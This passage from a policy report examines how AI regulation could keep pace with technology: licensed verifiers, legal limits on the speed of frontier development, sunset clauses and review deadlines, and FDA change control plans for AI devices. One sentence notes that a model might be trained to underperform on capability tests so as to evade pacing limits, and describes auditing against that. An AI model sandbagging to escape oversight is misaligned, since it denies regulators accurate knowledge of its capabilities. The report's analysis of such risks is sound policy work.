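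An applicant for a licence would have to submit a plan that lists its tests and methods and explains how they will "keep pace with technological and organizational changes" in AI development. The Under Secretary of Commerce could grant the licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete. A verifier could also lose its licence for departing from its plan, but only if the departure seriously impaired its work, so it could adopt a better test with little risk of losing its licence.

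Once running, the system would be much faster than rulemaking. Verifiers would report at least every six months. If a new capability showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the verifier would have seven days to say so, and the developer another 21 to send officials its response along with the verifier's opinion of it:

7 + 21 = 28 days.

If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

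Licensing verifiers is a serious answer to the claim that rulemaking takes longer than a model generation, at least for the choice of tests. It does not help decide which developers the law should cover. A developer whose models stayed under 10^26 FLOP would not need a verifier, however up to date the verifiers' methods were.

### Capture, scarce experts and a new office

A developer would choose its own verifier and would have reason to choose a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Issuers of mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed.

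The bill has several protections against this. The verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress a bad one. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check the findings. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved proved not safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

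Other provisions are weaker. The bill forbids payment that depends on the results of large developers' yearly audits, but it leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to the agency. It also gives licensed verifiers immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. That might persuade cautious firms to enter the market, but a merely careless verifier would have little to fear beyond losing its licence.

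A shortage of expertise may be a harder problem than corruption. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, so a strict independence rule would shrink the pool. Verifiers would also have few customers, and one with only three clients could hardly afford to lose any of them. Officials would hesitate to revoke a licence if they had licensed only two verifiers. The sponsors seem to have expected these problems, because the bill would require GAO to report every year on how many verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

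The licensing office would need expertise of its own to recognise when a verifier's methods had become obsolete. The bill lets it convene expert panels for this. But within 180 days of enactment the new office would have to finish rules on verifiers, on safety frameworks and on which changes to a model require a new assessment, all through notice and comment. Commerce needed longer than that just to propose its reporting rule. Very large developers would then have up to a year after the first suitable verifier got its licence to hire one. Even if the office met its deadline, that could mean waiting

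180 + 365 = 545 days,

plus the time needed to approve the first licence.

The draft SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies, as Hashim and colleagues report. Developers could not choose a lenient evaluator, but the government would have to recruit the experts itself. The government could also combine the two approaches by licensing verifiers and using a small team of its own to check a sample of their work.

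### Slowing development to a speed institutions can follow

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. AI, he wrote, moves at lightning pace by comparison. Most remedies for the pacing problem try to make institutions faster. By that autumn, Amodei was also arguing for slowing AI down.

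Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for legal speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. His company would have to obey such limits, but as one of the leaders it might also benefit if they made it harder for others to catch up.

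The draft SAFE AI Act, released on 2 December according to Targeted News Service, would put a version of this into law. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, such as compute. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

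A limit of this kind answers the claim about slow rulemaking from the other side. If a limit held the length of tasks that AI can complete to one doubling a year, the 32-fold growth expected over 18 months would shrink to a factor of

2^(18 ÷ 12) ≈ 2.8.

If the speed of development were limited, a rule that took 18 months to write would still roughly describe the models its drafters had studied. But the draft has an 18-month delay of its own, so the fast growth could happen before the limit took effect.

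### Four ways to set the limit

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try pacing soon, but complains that nobody knows what it means or how to do it. He warns that if no one works out good mechanisms now, policymakers will adopt a flawed one later.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, published *How to pace the US frontier* in August 2026. A week earlier, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on the tools for pacing. The paper offers four options for pacing and describes all of them as tentative.

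| Option | The limit | What auditors would have to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary pause | All compute goes to serving outside customers | That the company trains nothing new |
| Compute shares | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes | Where the compute goes |
| Older models only | Companies may use AI for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months ago | Which uses count as AI research |
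| Risk cap | For example, a 1% chance a month of human extinction or permanent loss of control | The company's plans, safeguards and models |

The shares would leave 5% of compute for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish their safety research because regulators would struggle to tell it apart from capabilities work. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would be funding research that its competitors could read.

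The nine-month rule ages better than most of the thresholds in AI law. It moves forward by itself, and a training date is much easier to check than a capability. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the models doing the research could handle tasks about a sixth as long as the newest models can, since

2^(9 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 5.7.

The AI Futures Project thinks a risk cap would be the best system if governments could run it well, because it rewards safer methods as well as slower progress. Its numbers show how difficult that is. With three frontier companies, each at 1% a month and independent of the others, the combined chance of disaster over 18 months would be

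1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%.

That is close to the 40% target its authors call achievable. But pacing is meant to lengthen the dangerous period, and over 30 months the same monthly cap would allow a total of about 60%. Officials would have to tighten the cap as development slowed, using estimates on which experts disagree widely.

### Competition, measurement and authority

The most common objection is that American limits would let China win. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need around a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn much from American models and methods. Slower progress would also leave less for spies to steal while companies improved their security, and the United States could speed up again if China got close.

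That reply is plausible for a short slowdown, but it assumes that Chinese developers would progress much more slowly once they had no newer American models to copy, which nobody has tested. A short slowdown would also be of limited help to slow institutions. A year would be long enough for the European Commission to change its threshold, but OSHA took more than four years even for standards with deadlines. The AI Futures Project expects that international agreements, if governments can reach them, would add years or even decades.

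Measurement is a more basic difficulty. To limit the growth of capabilities, a regulator needs a measure that stays meaningful as models improve, and developers might train a model to do badly on it. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually catch this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of cheating. Limits on compute are easier to verify, but companies would keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. Pacing therefore does not refute the claims about definitions and compute thresholds, and it adds terms that a statute would have to define, such as "AI research" and "external customer".

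The government also needs legal authority. Companies could adopt limits voluntarily, but the AI Futures Project acknowledges that some of its options may need approval from Congress. An agency with the power to compel audits might need it too. The SAFE AI Act would expressly grant that power, which should satisfy the Supreme Court.

Giving officials express authority would not prevent them from abusing it. The AI Futures Project warns that a hostile government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, whereas the same compute share would apply to every frontier developer. The Commerce Department's private letter to Anthropic gives companies reason to prefer the compute limit, even though it is cruder.

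## Laws that expire or must be reviewed

A sunset clause can remove a rule that has stopped making sense by making it expire unless it is renewed. A limit on the speed of AI development would give lawmakers more time but would not remove the rule. Under a sunset clause, the people who want to keep a law have to assemble a majority, a burden that normally falls on those who want to change it. Periodic review is milder because the rule stays in force if officials do nothing.

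### The argument for temporary laws

In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) traces sunset clauses to the colonial legislatures, most of which had committees by the 1770s to report on expiring laws. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton argued that this would make Congress debate the need for an army at least every two years.

On paper, temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. But getting anything through Congress takes so much effort that this default often decides the outcome. Gersen thinks temporary laws have three advantages where lawmakers are very uncertain:

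- Lawmakers know more when they vote on renewal than they did at the start.
- People often overestimate a newly recognised danger. A temporary law lets Congress respond without committing itself for decades.
- Companies usually know more than legislators about their own industry. A company that misleads them may pay for it when it needs their votes again.

This fits frontier AI well, but Gersen is cautious about how much it proves. Congress kept extending a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that it had little effect on hiring. Companies may also behave differently under a law they expect to end. For example, an AI developer might put off building an expensive testing team, which would make the law look less useful than a permanent version would have been.

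The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás applies the idea to technology. Her 2015 post on the law blog Balkinization recommends sunset clauses for fields where innovation quickly makes law obsolete. She also proposes "sunrise" clauses, which delay a rule until regulators know more or the product is in wide use. Her paper *Innovation experimentalism in the age of the sharing economy* gives driverless cars as an example.

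The obvious objection to laws that expire or must be reviewed is that they create uncertainty, the same problem Nielson saw in rules that change easily. Ranchordas (2015) argues in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary to keep the law in line with society, which makes the law more dependable in the long run. That seems right for a test that will soon be useless, but less so for security measures that take years to produce benefits.

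Another objection is that every renewal gives lobbyists a new opportunity. Suppose a law is worth v a year to a company, and the company values each year's benefit at a fraction δ of the year before. In Gersen's model a permanent law is then worth v ÷ (1 − δ). By the same reasoning, a law that lasts n years is worth

v × (1 − δ^n) ÷ (1 − δ).

With an annual discount factor δ of 0.9, a seven-year law is worth 1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 52% as much to the company as a permanent one. The company should therefore spend less to get it, but will have to lobby again at renewal. Gersen concludes that total lobbying spending could be higher or lower than for a permanent law.

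Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, argues that sunset clauses harm the political process and doubts that they tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Fagan and Faure (2012), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, find her case compelling for tax law but think she applies it too broadly.

The American states ran the largest trial of such laws. From 1976, about half of them passed laws that ended agencies or regulations unless the legislature renewed them after a review. The reviews took a lot of work, and the idea soon fell out of favour. Gersen quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who guessed that the only regulations eliminated were trivial ones that legislatures would have repealed anyway.

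### A chemical security programme that never came back

A law can also lapse when almost everyone wants to keep it. In 2007, the US federal government set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which required plants with dangerous chemicals to protect them from terrorists. The programme's authority was due to expire in late July 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) records that the House voted 409–1 to extend it for two years. Opposition in the Senate then blocked a motion to take up the bill, and the programme expired on 28 July.

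Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, argued that the programme burdened business and duplicated other agencies' work. He had some evidence, because GAO had found overlapping requirements in six of the eight other programmes it examined. But GAO had also found possible gaps at plants the law exempted. A sunset is supposed to make Congress weigh such findings, but the Senate never voted on the bill.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, had to stop inspecting plants. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that the agency could no longer make plants report their chemicals or carry out their security plans. The agency also closed its system for checking employees against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot search themselves.

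The agency's head of chemical security gave figures four months later. Murray (2023), in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*, reports that her staff had been checking about 9,000 names and inspecting 160 sites a month, and that more than a third of the inspections found security gaps. At that rate, the 40 months to the end of November 2026 would have included

40 × 9,000 = 360,000 checks and 40 × 160 = 6,400 inspections.

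Murray, who was campaigning for renewal, went too far when she wrote that the agency would probably have identified a known or suspected terrorist during those four months. The checks had found just over ten people with possible ties to terrorism since they began in late 2015, or roughly one every nine months, so four months without a match would not have been unusual.

The programme has not returned. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, reports that plants now manage their own security and that the people GAO interviewed considered the loss of watchlist checks the biggest problem. The agency's chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, so Congress could not restore the programme by changing the expiry date alone.

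The lapse also stopped a rule that the agency had been preparing before July 2023 to strengthen the programme's physical and cybersecurity standards. If a frontier AI regulator lost its authority halfway through revising its tests, neither the old tests nor the new ones would apply to developers.

### A cybersecurity law on short extensions

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share information about cyber threats with each other or the government. It imposes few burdens and has support from both parties, business groups and the Trump administration. Congress has still failed to renew it for more than a few months at a time:

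- The original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and the law lapsed during a government shutdown.
- In November 2025, Congress revived it until the end of January 2026. It lapsed again, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).
- A further extension ran to the end of September 2026, as The IT Nerd's *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (2026) notes.
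- A stopgap funding law then moved the date to 11 December 2026. The president signed it on 2 September.

*Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the annual defence bill contains a ten-year extension of the 2015 law, but the Senate version does not. Paul, who now chairs the Senate committee responsible, won't accept a long renewal without a provision to stop officials from pressuring social media companies over what people post. His condition has little to do with whether the law works. An expiry date gives a determined opponent something to bargain with, and Congress can expect similar demands when AI laws come up for renewal.

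The practical damage seems modest so far. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that share threat data, says he has not seen "too much change", though he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from joining in. A Senate bill introduced during the 2025 shutdown would have retroactively protected companies for what they shared during the lapse.

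Daniel also wants Congress to update the law for AI, with definitions that cover distillation attacks on AI models. He thinks the 2015 wording could be read to cover much of this, but new definitions would help. The expiry date was an ideal occasion to write them, but fourteen months later Congress was still arguing about the date.

### Drug fees and the agency that depends on them

Congress has a much better record of renewing the fees that drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products. It first authorised them for five years in 1992, and renewed them in 1997, 2002, 2007, 2012, 2017 and 2022. The current authority ends in September 2027.

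The main reason is that the FDA depends on the fees, which cover well over half the cost of regulating human drugs. If they stopped, the agency would have to lay off reviewers, companies would wait longer for decisions, and patients would wait longer for new drugs. CFATS had no similar pressure for renewal, because many of the companies it covered would save money if it ended.

The FDA also prepares a proposal for renewal before the deadline. It negotiates performance goals with the industry, such as deciding on 90% of ordinary applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them for review, and consults patients and the public. It sends Congress its recommendations by 15 January of the year the fees expire, which leaves Congress more than eight months to act.

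Lawmakers have used these renewal bills to update drug law more generally. In 2007 they let the FDA order safety studies of drugs already on sale, and in 2012 they created a faster route for "breakthrough" treatments. This is close to what advocates of sunset clauses hope for. But the process can still go wrong, as in 2022, when lawmakers had to remove most of the policy changes to pass the renewal in time, and the president signed it on the day the old authority ended.

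An agency's authority to charge fees can also depend on short extensions. The stopgap that extended the cybersecurity law also extended the EPA's power to charge fees under the main chemical safety law (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*).

If developers funded an AI regulator and needed its approval to sell their models, they would have a reason to support its renewal. But the regulator would have to negotiate with the companies that paid its staff. The FDA collects fees from many companies, whereas an AI regulator might rely on five or six, so losing the goodwill of one could cost it a large share of its budget.

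### Five-year reviews that take eleven

Periodic review avoids the risk of a law lapsing by accident, but officials can miss the review deadline. Since 1977, the Clean Air Act has required the EPA to review its national limits on six common air pollutants every five years, but the agency has often taken longer to issue its final decisions.

| Pollutant | Years of final decisions | Years between them |
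| --- | --- | --- |
| Ozone | 1997, 2008, 2015, 2020 | 11, 7, 5 |
| Fine and coarse particles | 1997, 2006, 2012, 2020 | 9, 6, 8 |
| Lead | 1978 (first limit), 2008, 2016 | 30, 8 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 1996, 2010, 2018 | 14, 8 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 1996, 2010, 2019 | 14, 9 |
| Carbon monoxide | 1994, 2011 | 17 |

Only one of the 13 gaps is as short as five years, and the average is

146 ÷ 13 ≈ 11 years.

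The table leaves out decisions that a new administration reopened early, such as the 2024 tightening of the particle limit. In many of the reviews, the EPA kept the existing limit, which is a legitimate result.

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its air quality standards by a deadline, so anyone can sue if the agency misses it. Judges usually rule for the plaintiff and set a date for the review. In a 1989 case about sulphur dioxide, a federal appeals court held that judges could make the agency decide whether to revise the standard but could not dictate the decision.

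A lawsuit can force an agency to review its rules. In 1978 the EPA limited lead in air to 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre, and it kept that limit for decades while evidence of harm to children grew. Environmentalists in Missouri sued in 2004, and a court ordered a review. In 2008 the agency cut the limit to 0.15 micrograms.

A scheduled review can become an excuse for delay. In September 2011 the White House told the EPA to withdraw a stricter ozone limit, partly because the agency was due to reconsider the standard in 2013. The EPA did not finish that review until October 2015, under a court-ordered deadline.

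A fixed deadline that courts can enforce is still better than an open-ended duty like the European Commission's, which has no deadline to enforce. But a lawsuit takes a year or more, and AI developers release several generations of models in that time. The FRONTIER Act's two-year threshold reviews would work better if the law also set a consequence for missing one, such as requiring the agency to publish its evidence and explain the delay to Congress.

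### Rules that expire unless officials review them

The Department of Health and Human Services tried to combine review with expiry. In January 2021, on the last full day of President Trump's first term, it published a rule under which most of its regulations would expire unless officials assessed them on time. Officials would normally have had ten years from the date a regulation was issued, and five years for regulations that were already old.

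The department had a real problem. Its analysis, done partly with AI, found that it had never edited 85% of the regulations it had created before 1990. But it had roughly 18,000 regulations, most of them more than ten years old. Even 9,000 assessments in five years would have meant

9,000 ÷ (5 × 250) ≈ 7 every working day.

Officials could have saved time by assessing related regulations together, but they would still have had little time for new rules.

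Santa Clara County in California and several health and environmental groups sued over the rule in March 2021. The Biden administration postponed the rule twice and withdrew it in May 2022, before any regulation had expired under it. The administration concluded that the department had badly underestimated how much work the rule would require and how much harm unplanned expiry could do.

President Trump returned to the idea in April 2025 with an order telling energy and environmental agencies to put expiry dates in many of their rules. Agencies can extend a date by up to five years at a time. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees electricity and gas networks, responded that October with a direct final rule, which skips the proposal stage and takes effect unless someone raises a serious objection. It withdrew part of the rule two months later.

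The remaining regulations were due to expire on 5 December 2026. *FERC Sends ‘Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting’ Final Rule to OMB* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reports that the commission sent the White House another final rule at the start of November, and suggests that this rule will extend some of the expiry dates.

An agency with too many expiring rules is likely to extend them in bulk or accidentally let some lapse, without much thought about whether each rule still works. An AI regulator would start with only a few rules, so expiry dates would be more manageable. They would also be safer on details, such as which tests are required, than on the basic duty to test, because an expiry date on that duty would end it if officials fell behind on reviews.

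### Four kinds of expiry in AI law

The consequences of a lapse depend on what expires and who can renew it.

| What expires | Who must act to keep it | If nobody acts | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agency or programme | Congress | Testing and supervision stop | Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme, after 7 years |
| A rule | The agency | The requirement ends, but the agency can write another | Energy rules under the 2025 order |
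| A ban on state laws | Congress | States can regulate again | Great American AI Act draft, after 3 years |
| An emergency order | The official in charge | The company can resume its work | FRONTIER Act, after 45 or 90 days |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would end its federal testing programme seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The annual reports to Congress would provide the new evidence that Gersen thinks makes a second vote worthwhile. But a seven-year sunset is far too long to keep the definition of an advanced system current. At the recent pace, the length of tasks that AI can complete would double 23 times in that period.

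The bill's U.S. Senate text ends the programme but gives no end date for developers' duty to take part in it, or for the ban on deploying a model without doing so. Under a literal reading, developers could not comply after the programme closed, and so could not lawfully deploy a covered model. A judge would probably find that the duty ended with the programme, but Congress should say so in the bill. It could also let the programme continue for a year after a missed deadline, to prevent an abrupt shutdown like that of CFATS.

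The *Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* contrasts this preemption with the much broader ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025.

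When a ban on state laws expires, regulation may increase. Companies that wanted a single national rule would have to persuade Congress to renew the ban, while supporters of state regulation could wait. Putting that burden on the companies is sensible if nobody knows whether the federal rules will work, but the expiry date would leave developers unsure whether they would face state rules again in the fourth year.

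However, the draft would also end the legal powers of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation after three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. The center would license the independent verification organizations. If the ban on state laws and the center's powers both expired, the states would regain their power just as the federal system lost its licensing office. If Congress renewed only the ban, the states and the federal government might both be unable to supervise development properly. Congress could avoid this by making the ban last only as long as the center kept its powers.

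Congress would have some evidence for that decision. Verifiers would report within a year and then every six months, so there could be five rounds of reports by the third anniversary. The same draft would extend the 2015 cybersecurity law through fiscal year 2035, which suggests that its sponsors did not want short expiry dates for everything.

The FRONTIER Act uses expiry on a much smaller scale. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the July version would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would lapse after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to court.

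To restrict a model for a full year, the Secretary would typically need a provisional order, a final order and three renewals:

45 + (4 × 90) = 405 days.

That is a reasonable amount of work for one dangerous model. The Secretary would not need a vote in Congress, so a senator with an unrelated demand could not force the order to lapse. A forgotten restriction would also expire automatically. Commerce's letter to Anthropic had no time limit.

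The short terms carry a risk, because a model may be just as dangerous on day 91 and an understaffed office may not have finished retesting it. The Secretary could also keep renewing an order on weak evidence unless judges examined each finding properly. Congress could reduce both problems by requiring the department to begin its reassessment a month before an order expires and to give the developer the results.

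## How the FDA approves future changes to AI medical devices in advance

With reviews and expiry dates, officials revisit a decision after the technology has changed. When the FDA authorises a medical device that uses AI, however, it can also authorise in advance a set of later software changes that the manufacturer can then make without applying again. This is probably the best working example of adaptive regulation applied to AI.

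The FDA has traditionally judged a device at one point in time and expected it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A manufacturer that later made a significant change generally had to submit the device again. That works for an artificial hip, but a company that sells software for reading X-rays can improve it whenever it gets more images to train on, and a new application each time is expensive. Manufacturers in Europe face a similar rule. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, they often respond by selling a version that never changes, and its accuracy falls as patients and medical practice change.

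### From a discussion paper to final guidance

The FDA proposed "predetermined change control plans" in a discussion paper in April 2019. Congress gave it explicit authority to approve them on 29 December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and the agency published draft guidance in April 2023. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) was issued as final guidance on 4 December 2024, five years and eight months after the discussion paper. OSHA's standards took about two years longer on average, but they are binding on employers, while the FDA's guidance is mostly recommendations.

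The FDA's earlier guidance took its definitions of AI and machine learning from President Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked 47 days after the guidance was published. The FDA issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. The FDA Group's *RA/QA News Roll* (2025), a trade newsletter, reports that the agency removed references to Biden-era AI policy. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same basic mechanism as before.

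The FDA authorised plans before the guidance was final. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports on a study of devices from 2023 to 2025 in which the first plan dates from the third quarter of 2023. Manufacturers may have been more cautious. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counts 34 radiology devices with plans, 22 of which the FDA cleared in 2025.

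### The three parts of a plan

A manufacturer submits its plan with the application for the device, and the FDA reviews the two together. The FDA asks for three documents:

1. **Description of modifications.** This lists each planned change and how well the device should perform afterwards. It also covers how often updates will come, and whether every hospital will get the same one.
2. **Modification protocol.** This sets out the data, retraining methods, tests and pass marks for each change, and how the company will tell users. The manufacturer has to choose the pass marks in advance.
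3. **Impact assessment.** This weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will keep the risks under control.

The planned changes should be few and specific, and must stay within the device's intended use. A plan can cover software that updates itself, though the FDA suggests limiting how far it can change. The manufacturer will generally need a new submission to alter the plan.

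Section 515C also closes two loopholes in the most common route to market, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, in the U.S. Code, requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't get a poor product cleared by promising to improve it. It also requires competitors to compare their own devices with the version that the FDA reviewed, not one that the manufacturer has since updated under its plan.

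If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the law generally treats the device as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seek a court order or have the device seized.

### Inside the plan and outside it

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspected cases up the radiologist's queue. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software on new images to raise its sensitivity, the share of misplaced tubes it catches. The FDA uses letters in place of figures, but the plan might require a rise from 85% to 90%. If the retrained software reaches 90% on the agreed test, the manufacturer updates the label, tells users, records the change and releases the new version. If it reaches only 87%, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

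Suppose the manufacturer uses the same images to train the software to spot collapsed lungs, and it spots them as accurately as it spots tubes. That change still falls outside the plan and needs a new submission, because the FDA has never considered what happens to patients when the software misses a collapsed lung.

In another of the FDA's examples, the manufacturer of an intensive-care monitor retrains it to better detect unstable patients. The company then notices that the monitor can now also predict instability before it starts. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the company must file a new submission before it can advertise this ability.

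Fibresolve is a real device that has gone through an update of this kind. It reads lung scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease, and the FDA authorised it in 2024 with a plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, compared the new version with the original on the same 300 patients. The new version found 37 of the 83 who had the disease, and the original found 34:

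37/83 − 34/83 ≈ 3.6 percentage points.

The 95% interval for that difference ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points. The plan required the developers to show that the new version was no more than 10 points worse, so it passed easily. The new version also did slightly better at ruling out the disease in the other 217 patients. Both gains could be due to chance, but the plan did not require an improvement.

The developers had added a transformer to the original's older type of neural network, along with data on age, sex and lung capacity. The plan could accommodate a new design because the test measured how well the device performed its task.

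A 10-point margin is generous for a tool that finds only 41% of cases. With an equally wide interval, a version that found three patients fewer than the original would also have passed:

−3.6 − 4.8 = −8.4, which is above −10.

Five such updates in a row would cut the number of patients found from 34 to 19 if the developers compared each version only with the one before. Fibresolve's developers must compare each update with the original and also keep overall sensitivity above 30%, and either requirement would stop the decline. An AI regulator that approved updates in advance would need similar protection against small losses of safety that add up. It would also want independent testers, since several of the people who ran this comparison work for the manufacturer.

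### Few plans and thin public records

Most manufacturers of AI devices have not used the system. According to Eglovitch, the researchers found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. If 28 of the 43 plans came in 2024, only 15 are left for 2023 and 2025, yet the radiology study found 22 in 2025 among radiology devices alone. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear, but the FDA's database and its summaries of individual devices disagreed for 9 of the 34 radiology devices.

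The public records are also incomplete. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026), the 2023–2025 study, checked whether each plan's public record covered the planned changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would hear about updates. Eglovitch reports that 72% covered all four. The radiology study found no public summary that described continuous monitoring of a device's performance or specified what drop in accuracy would trigger retraining. Manufacturers can keep trade secrets out of the summaries, so the FDA may have seen these details even though the hospitals that buy the devices have not.

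Dabek and colleagues could not identify what was hindering manufacturers. Inexperience does not seem to be the main obstacle, since companies with varying levels of experience had obtained plans. A more likely obstacle is that a company has to know what it will want to change before it has sold the first version. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* criticizes the EU's plan to copy the system for this reason, because developers of innovative AI often can't predict their changes that early.

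### When adaptation is worth the cost

In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen looked for similar arrangements in American health, safety and environmental regulation. They found few programmes in which officials had committed in advance to re-examining a rule and had arranged to gather new evidence for that purpose. Periodic review alone meets only the first of these two conditions.

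Change control plans also meet it only partly. They let the product change but leave the FDA's requirements the same. The manufacturer produces evidence about each update but normally keeps it in its own files, so officials may not see it until the company next applies to the FDA. A frontier AI regulator that used such plans should ask for the results of every update, which would also help it improve its tests.

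In *Adaptive Regulation* (2019), Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener explain when it makes sense to design a rule for change. A simplified version of the trade-off is that a review is worthwhile if

p × B > M + S,

where p is the chance that new evidence will justify a change, B is the benefit of making it, M is the cost of gathering the evidence and deciding, and S is the cost of instability to everyone who relied on the old rule.

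A frontier AI regulator should therefore expect to revise its tests far more often than its security rules. Tests have a higher p than security rules. They also have a lower S, because replacing a test costs a company much less than rebuilding a data centre.

Bennear and Wiener also distinguish adjustments that officials decide on from those that happen automatically. A change control plan is close to automatic, because no official has to approve an update that passes. The AI Diffusion rule's self-adjusting threshold was fully automatic. Automatic adjustment is fast, but it works only for changes that somebody foresaw.

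If regulators know too little to write a rule, they can gather evidence in a regulatory sandbox, where companies test products under supervision with some rules relaxed. Regulators could learn how an AI tool affects patients in a few hospitals, but they would learn little about what millions of users, some of them malicious, might do with a general-purpose model.

### From medical devices to frontier models

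The FDA now faces a version of this problem itself. HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) notes that generative systems can accept open-ended requests, do several tasks and answer similar questions differently. No single error rate therefore describes them. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on such devices. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in it and stresses that it is not even draft guidance. If final guidance took as long as it did after the FDA's 2019 paper, it would arrive in April 2032.

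Under one idea in the paper, the developer of a general-purpose model could file information about it for device manufacturers to use. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to prove that its own device was safe and effective. The FDA would therefore keep regulating particular uses. A frontier AI regulator can't rely on that approach, because it has to regulate the model itself.

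Some of the method would still apply to frontier AI. A developer could agree tests and pass marks with the regulator before updating a model, compare each update with the version that officials had reviewed, and keep the old version ready as a fallback. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the agency would have to decide which changes to a model need a new assessment. It could let updates within an approved plan go ahead and send the rest to a licensed verifier. The EU's AI Act already exempts changes to high-risk systems from a new assessment if the provider defined them in advance, although *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail the provider must give.

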